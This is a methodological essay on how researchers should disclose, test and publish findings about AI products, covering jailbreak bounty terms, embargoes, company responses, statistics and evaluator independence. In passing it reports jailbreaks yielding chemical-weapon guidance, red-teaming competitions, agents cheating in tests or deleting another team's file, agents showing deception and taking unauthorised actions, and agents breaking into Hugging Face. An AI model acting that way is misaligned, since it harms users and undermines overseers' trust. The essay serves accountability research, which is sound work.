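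The other large developers offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and content problems from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they got no acknowledgement and found no way to explain a jailbreak method rather than report a single answer. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it evidence that its model would give guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

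Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which a victim's lawyer could later use. Researchers have legal worries too, since a report can amount to admitting they breached the company's terms, and the safe harbours companies offer often exclude content problems.

A single place to report would remove some of these obstacles. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that turns one submission into a standard report. It can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases, though it can't make a company act on it. The system accepts flaws of every kind, including behavioural ones, and researchers can also download the finished report without sending it to anyone.

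### Conditions of silence

Some reporting channels require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of both. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a known date, these agreements let the company keep a finding secret indefinitely.

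If a model gives a dangerous answer about weapons, researchers can justify keeping the input and the answer secret even after the developer fixes the model. The same input may work on other companies' models, and the answer remains dangerous. These risks don't justify hiding that the product failed, how often it failed, or how long the company took to respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw much the same distinction, and call on developers to make four changes:

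- **Narrower agreements:** researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Published criteria:** developers would explain how they judge a jailbreak's severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- **Permanent channels:** programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two on a single topic.
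- **Sharing between companies:** developers would routinely exchange data on jailbreaks and on the defences that work.

Anthropic already comes close to the first of these for cyberattacks. Its programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other companies and publish once they have coordinated the timing of publication. The programme followed the US government's reported suspension of the model over its hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons.

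In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer under a limited embargo. It would then publish how often each model fails and how long each company takes to fix it. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs a non-profit organisation that tests models for developers. Their proposals would still serve the public, provided the clearing house could publish against a developer's wishes. Its rules would have to guarantee this, because participating companies would fund its rewards.

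A clearing house is less necessary for behavioural findings, because they seldom contain anything that has to stay secret. But its figures on how long companies take to act would be very useful, since researchers now have to guess whether private notice leads to a fix. Until one exists, anyone who plans to publish a behavioural study should not send the results to a programme that requires indefinite silence.

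### How companies have responded

The best evidence that companies respond comes from face-analysis software in 2018. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii identified a person's gender. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies a copy of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, 52 days before the *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018.

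*Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, using photographs that the researchers had not shared with any company. The gap in the table is the difference between each service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Time until the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 days |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 days |
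| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 days |

The day counts appear to start in December, because Buolamwini was able to present IBM's new results in February. If so, no company released a new version during the notice period. IBM released its version two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had probably started work when it received the paper. IBM was the quickest of the three companies and closed the least of its gap. Three companies are too few to show a pattern, but a researcher who retests early may see only the hasty repairs.

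*Actionable Auditing* also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points. Nobody had measured either in 2017, so they may have improved too. But when Raji and colleagues tested Amazon in October 2019, after *Actionable Auditing* had named it, its gap on the same task was half a point. They used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Naming several rivals together may help, because none wants to be the last to improve.

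A company's claim that it has fixed a problem needs checking. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, but the independent retest found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

The Bing Chat study, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), had a less encouraging result. It analysed answers from 5,759 conversations between August and early October 2023. A third of the answers contained factual errors, such as wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. In another 40% or so, the chatbot avoided the question. The groups told Microsoft about some of the problems, and Microsoft said it would address them. A month later they took another sample and found little had changed.

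Microsoft had suggested that people use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive subjects, but left "Balanced" as the default. That left users to avoid errors themselves, though most would never have seen the advice. After the final report, Microsoft said it had taken steps to improve its chatbots before the US presidential election and now relied more on trusted sources, Techzine reported.

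AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem, but their retest shows only that Microsoft had not fixed it within about a month. A retest that soon would also have found no new version from any of the three companies in *Gender Shades*. Still, voters in October 2023 could not have waited half a year, so the result does show that private promises would not have protected them.

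More recent products have sometimes changed much faster. The share of revealing images from Grok fell sharply within ten days of AI Forensics' first study. Newspapers around the world were covering the scandal by then, so the drop can't be attributed to any single study. Products also change before researchers publish, as ChatGPT-5 did between the two rounds of tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

Nobody has systematically compared how companies respond to private notice alone and to immediate publication, so the question remains unsettled. The existing cases suggest that publicity makes a fix more likely and that private notice alone often achieves little. They don't support the idea that a company needs months of silence before it will act.

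### Between silence and full publication

Researchers can often get most of the benefit of notice without a long embargo, most simply by giving the company a few days. That is enough time to find a serious error, block the worst outputs and prepare a reply. Reuters, for instance, left five days between first seeking comment on its Grok test and starting its second round.

When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero and Anthropic both shorten the disclosure deadline to seven days, because users are in danger now and secrecy no longer protects them. This rule suits many behavioural findings better than the customary 90 days. Users of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice are in a similar position, even though no attacker is involved, so seven days is a sensible upper limit for such findings. The researcher might allow another week if the company shows it is working on a fix, as Anthropic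 does for software developers, but should publish sooner if the warning is about to lose its value, for example just before an election.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the developer. The announcement names the developer, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, an entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and accepts that it may bring some companies unwelcome attention over problems that only they can solve.

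An early announcement works well for the painkiller case. Users need to know which chatbot gives wrong doses and roughly how often, but they don't need the 200 questions. The announcement also makes a repair harder to hide, because the public knows that a report exists and when the company received it. An early announcement works badly for the photo app, because naming the app and saying what it does gives abusers everything they need. The researcher could announce only that the company has received a report about a serious safety problem and that the results will follow on a stated day. Even that may prompt curious people to look for the problem, so it is safer for a company with many products than for one with a single app.

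A researcher can report a finding privately to a regulator, which, unlike an outside researcher, can demand internal records and order a company to keep evidence. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, the European Commission has classed Bing as a very large search engine, so Microsoft must assess and reduce the risks Bing poses to elections. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics pointed out that Microsoft's first transparency report under the Act, in November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat only once. A private report to the Commission would have given it a reason to ask Microsoft for more information.

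A report to a regulator doesn't warn users, and the regulator may be slow or lack power over the product, so it is a poor substitute for publishing the painkiller result. For the photo app it may be the best first step, because it puts pressure on the company without directing new abusers to the app. The researcher should give the regulator the planned publication date too, so that a slow investigation doesn't delay publication indefinitely.

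## What to publish and how to treat the company fairly

A company is entitled to an accurate account of its product, even if that account is unflattering. Readers also need accuracy, so most of what fairness requires makes the report more useful to them.

### Describing the test

A single setting can change a result substantially. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in 100 American cities, then looked for each name in official registries. The share of recommended doctors that matched a real one in the right city was 11% with web search off and 64% with it on. Publishing either figure as the model's accuracy without mentioning search would mislead readers.

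A fair report therefore gives:

- the product, the version and the route (website, app or API)
- the dates of the test and the country the researchers tested from
- the type of account, including whether it was free or paid and the age given at registration
- the settings, such as web search and memory, and which of them the researchers changed
- the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them and how often they sent each one
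- every outcome, including refusals, error messages and answers the researchers threw out

Consumer products often don't show an exact version. The date and time of the test are then the best substitute, because the company can look up which version it was running.

Researchers need to report refusals as carefully as failures. In Reuters' test, Grok failed to produce a sexualised image in 24 of 98 cases, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven. Leaving out the 24 would make Grok look worse than it was, while counting them all as refusals could overstate how well its safeguards worked, because some may have been server errors. Refusal rates can also depend on how a request is worded. An open model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested never refused one prompt asking for a list of names, but it refused 64–84% of requests for personal advice about doctors and nursing homes.

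Headlines often reduce such counts to whether a product ever failed, which is much less informative than how often it failed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) covered a test of five models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covered a 2025 competition organised by Gray Swan, a security company. According to Gray Swan (2025), contestants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, or about 82,000 per model. A model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would have failed about eight times, so it is unsurprising that all 22 failed at least once.

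A report should define what counts as one attempt before it gives a success rate, because the rate depends on that definition. Gray Swan counted 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of attempts, while The Decoder gave an average success rate of 12.7%. The two figures presumably come from different ways of counting attempts, such as by message or by conversation.

### Testing whether Grok had improved

Reuters tested Grok in two rounds about two weeks apart, and the share of requests that produced sexualised images fell from 82% (45 of 55) to 67% (29 of 43). X had just announced new restrictions, but the fall alone does not show that they were starting to work.

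A two-proportion test shows how surprising such a fall would be if nothing had changed:

1. Combine the two rounds to estimate a single rate: 74 of 98, or 0.755.
2. Calculate how much the gap between two rounds of these sizes would typically vary by chance (the standard error): √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) = 0.0875.
3. Divide the observed gap by that figure: (0.818 − 0.674) / 0.0875 gives *z* ≈ 1.64.

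If Grok's true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.10). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%, so the drop alone doesn't show that the product changed.

It doesn't show that the product stayed the same, either. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32, so the data are compatible with both no improvement and a large one. Reuters would have needed about 143 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%.

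The calculation assumes that the requests were independent, meaning that one result didn't make another more likely, but they probably weren't. One reporter sent several requests about the same colleague's photograph, and a chatbot that has complied once in a conversation may be more likely to comply again. If the 98 requests carried only as much information as 49 independent ones, *z* would drop to about 1.16 and *p* would rise to about 0.25.

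Ibrahim and Zaki had this problem because they asked about each city several times. With search off, the model's recommended hospitals matched the registry 9.9 points more often in the largest third of the cities than in the smallest. The gap was statistically significant when they treated every recommendation as independent. When they allowed for the repeated questions about each city, the interval for the gap ran from −0.6 to 21.3 points, so they could no longer rule out chance.

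The test also assumes that the two rounds used comparable prompts and that the reporters judged the pictures by the same standard. The Independent didn't report whether the second round repeated the first round's requests. If the reporters asked for something more extreme in late January, the rate could have fallen without any change to Grok. If they had sent identical requests in new conversations, they could have compared the rounds request by request, which often detects a change with fewer trials.

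Reuters reported the result fairly. It gave both counts, said it couldn't tell whether the difference came from a change to the model or its policies or from randomness, and asked X and xAI what they had changed. It was less precise about the other companies' products. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every request, but The Independent doesn't say how many each received. If a product refused 98 out of 98 requests, a reader could be fairly confident that its true failure rate was below about 3%, but if it refused 10 out of 10, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

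### When the company says the test was wrong

Companies whose products do badly in a study often reply that the researchers used the wrong settings or accessed the product the wrong way. Sometimes they are right, and a researcher who expects the objection can usually answer it with little effort.

#### Amazon's threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published a test of Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. The ACLU paid Amazon $12.33 to use the service and compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

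Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and returns only those above a threshold, which the customer can change. The ACLU said it had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that this was far too low for police work and recommended 99%. It also said it had run its own version of the test at 99%, against more than 850,000 faces, and found no false matches.

Both results could be correct. Raising the threshold removes weak matches but also some true ones. Amazon changed both the threshold and the collection of faces, so its test couldn't show how much the threshold affected results on the ACLU's photographs.

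The ACLU and Amazon mainly disagreed about which setting represented police use. Amazon's advice was weak evidence of what police actually did. In January 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known police customer, said it didn't use a threshold at all. It was therefore reasonable to test the default, just as it was to test Bing Chat on "Balanced" when Microsoft recommended "Precise" but didn't make it the default. But for about $12 more, the ACLU could have run the same photographs at a stricter threshold and published both results.

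#### Election questions through the API

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had a similar dispute in February 2024. Election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions that voters might ask, and judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate.

The researchers sent the questions through APIs, which let them treat all five models alike. Meta told the Associated Press that the results were "meaningless" because they didn't reflect what people would see in its chatbot.

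Meta had a point about testing through APIs, as Wang and colleagues' later comparison of websites with APIs confirms. But they found that the websites were less accurate on average, so Meta's objection doesn't show that voters were getting better answers. The API results also mattered because other organisations could build voter-information tools on these models. Meta's word "meaningless" was therefore too strong. The Proof News headline advising readers not to trust "AI" for election information was also too broad, because the test didn't cover the products most voters used.

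Typing 10 of the 26 questions into each company's chatbot would have taken an afternoon and helped both sides. Any large difference in the answers would have been worth reporting. Without such a check, the researchers should say how they obtained the answers in the headline or first paragraph, because few readers will reach the methods section.

#### Unusual conditions

*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported on a British government evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI objected that the test conditions were unlike ordinary use.

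That objection is strong against a claim about how often ordinary users will see such behaviour, but weak against a claim that the behaviour can happen, since people will eventually put widely used agents in unusual conditions. Researchers should decide which claim they are making before they run the test, and make the same claim in the title.

### A right of reply without a veto

These disputes are another reason to ask for the company's comments before publication. Brundage and colleagues, writing about invited audits, want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. The same approach works for uninvited research. The researcher sends the company the dates, settings and main figures, with enough examples to check them, and corrects any errors the company finds. If the company disagrees only with the interpretation, the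 researcher publishes the disagreement and keeps the conclusion.

A right of reply becomes a veto when the company can approve the draft, or when the researcher waits indefinitely for an answer. Softening a sentence in return for an interview also gives the company some control over what is published. Sending the company the findings without the draft avoids most of these problems, because it can then check the facts without negotiating over the wording.

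Researchers should publish a company's reply even if it is useless. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies", and The Independent's account quotes that reply alongside the fuller answers from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers should also report when a company doesn't answer, but they shouldn't treat its silence as an admission, because the company may be worried about lawsuits or the message may have gone to the wrong department.

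Companies sometimes reply with their own figures. Researchers should ask how many trials the company ran, on what date, with which settings and on whose data, just as they should report these details for their own figures. If the company won't answer, the researchers should tell readers so.

An accurate result can become unfair after publication if the product improves. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and auditors to retire findings once those conditions no longer apply. An outside researcher can do some of this by putting the test dates next to the main figure and adding a dated note when a new version replaces the one tested. Corrections should leave the old figure visible so that anyone who has quoted it can see what changed.

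### Naming the developer

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, began testing ten leading chatbots every month in 2024. For the first year it published only combined results, saying the problem affected the whole industry. In September 2025 it published the results for each chatbot. Inflection's chatbot had repeated false claims in 57% of its answers in August, and Claude in 10%. The average was 35%, up from 18% a year earlier.

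Combining results from several companies without naming them protects each company from an unfair ranking based on a few answers. But it is unfair to the better companies, which share the blame for the worst. It also leaves users unable to tell which product to avoid and puts little pressure on any company to improve. After *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, Raji and colleagues tested the company's gender classification and found a far smaller error gap. Researchers who test a public product should therefore normally name it, unless doing so would direct abusers to a little-known app.

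Researchers need more evidence to name a company than to criticise an industry. NewsGuard based its monthly figures on only 30 prompts per chatbot, putting each of ten false claims in three different ways. ChatGPT repeated false claims in 12 answers (40%) and Grok in 10 (33%), a difference too small to show which was worse. The gap between Claude, with 3, and Inflection's chatbot, with 17, is large enough to show that Claude did better. Readers of a table that ranks all ten chatbots may make both comparisons with equal confidence, so researchers should group products whose results are too close to separate.

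Hiding the models' names from testers also helps keep a test fair. In its 2025 competition, Gray Swan didn't tell contestants which models they were attacking, so their opinions of a company couldn't affect how hard they tried. Researchers can still publish the names afterwards.

#### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most ambitious attempt so far to name developers routinely. It covers 17 tests and has 78 reports, each on a named model. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes every result, so it can't quietly drop inconvenient ones. It also dates its measurements, keeps a public list of changes and lets readers report errors.

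*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between OpenAI's two models may be a difference of only a few runs, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between either and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

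Gray Swan has several ties to the companies it ranks. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, leads the OpenAI committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the 2025 competition. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan appears to grade its own product too, since it sells protection for AI models under the name Cygnet, and the tracker's changelog for 2 December mentions results for an Nvidia model with "Gray Swan Cygnet".

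Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. Some of the results also count against favouritism. Two Google models were the least vulnerable to hidden instructions, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with a 94.3% chance of failing within 15 different attacks. But an OpenAI model came first in the cheating test, which outsiders can't rerun because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. An independent laboratory could settle most doubts by rerunning a sample of those scenarios on the OpenAI models. Until then, anyone who quotes the ranking should mention Kolter's role in the same paragraph.

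### What to withhold

Gray Swan has a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, since published scenarios could end up in the data that companies use to train new models. Other researchers withhold material to protect people. In both cases, outsiders are less able to check the result.

| Withheld material | Reason | What outsiders can't check | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Companies could train on them, or abusers could copy them | Whether the prompts were fair and typical | Publish a harmless sample; let another team run the rest in confidence |
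| Outputs | They may be dangerous, degrading or illegal to share | Whether the researchers labelled them correctly | Publish the labelling rules and how often two reviewers agreed |
| Names of people and businesses | A true result could still damage someone's reputation | Individual cases | Publish totals and the code that produced them |

Researchers can keep prompts secret and still prove that they didn't change them after seeing the results. They run the file of prompts through a program that produces a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single letter. If they publish the hash before the test, a reviewer who later sees the file in confidence can confirm that it hasn't changed. Ibrahim and Zaki recorded a hash for every set of prompts before they sent any of them.

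Their study is also a good model for withholding names. They checked the recommended financial firms against disciplinary disclosures in official records. With search off, 18.3% of the recommendations that matched a registered firm were for one with such a disclosure, compared with 5.1% of all registered firms. With search on, the share fell to 1.7%. Withholding the names made the report less lively but was fairer to the firms, because a disclosure records a past event and may be minor, and the firms did nothing to cause the AI recommendations.

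Ibrahim and Zaki published only totals, left out categories small enough to identify someone, and released no table that linked a name to a disclosure or rating. They did release their code. The registries are public, so a determined person could rebuild the table, but withholding it still prevents harm by people who wouldn't make that effort. It hinders other researchers little, because they can rerun every step themselves.

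They also warned that their results could damage trust in AI assistants more than the evidence justified, and limited their claims to the models, services and dates they had tested. The warning was needed because a journalist could easily turn the 11% match rate into a headline saying that AI invents nine out of ten doctors. That rate applies only with search off, and "unmatched" doesn't mean "invented". The main method missed real doctors in the suburbs, and including them raised the rate to 12.9%. Another 46% of the unmatched names belonged to a real clinician in another city, though many of those may be coincidences. The safest way to prevent such a headline is to state the result correctly in the summary.

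Withholding failed prompts, abandoned versions of the test or results that contradict the main finding protects only the researcher, because publishing them is embarrassing but endangers nobody. A researcher who leaves them out is reporting selectively, as companies do when they publish only their best benchmark scores.

### Money, free access and control over the text

Testing a product without the company's invitation can be cheap. Ibrahim and Zaki spent $183 on the proprietary model, mostly on web searches. Researchers who pay such sums themselves owe the company nothing, and the company can't edit what they write.

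Invited testers rarely have that freedom. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent the team that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation could cover. METR disclosed all this and stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether a deletion is harmless or serious.

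Companies also have reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees. Anthropic wants its evaluators to see the unpublished material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

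Uninvited researchers see far less than invited evaluators, but the company has no say in how much they publish. Readers of an invited evaluation have to take the evaluator's word for whatever stays private. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a redacted version while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. When a company removes the main evidence from the public version, a regulator should always see it.

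Companies and evaluators have begun to define independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, goes further and asks that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's list of evaluators includes Accenture, a consulting firm that has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the last condition.

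Critics consider even the Forum's rules too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the Forum's member organisations share funders and former staff with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the Forum's detailed standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't address the hope of being invited back, which may lead an evaluator to soften a report without being asked. Shared funding doesn't prove that a particular finding is wrong, but the worry about future access is hard to answer while companies choose their own evaluators.

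Uninvited researchers face less of that pressure, but they may still want free credits, a place in a bounty programme or a job. Many also stand to gain from finding faults. The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI when it published ChatGPT's errors in court filings, campaign groups raise money by exposing dangers, and NewsGuard sells data that helps chatbots avoid the false claims it tests for. A short statement at the top of the report can cover all of this. It should name whoever paid for the work and the accounts, list any free access, and disclose jobs, shares, consulting or lawsuits involving the company or its rivals. It should also record whether anyone outside the team saw the text before publication and what they changed.
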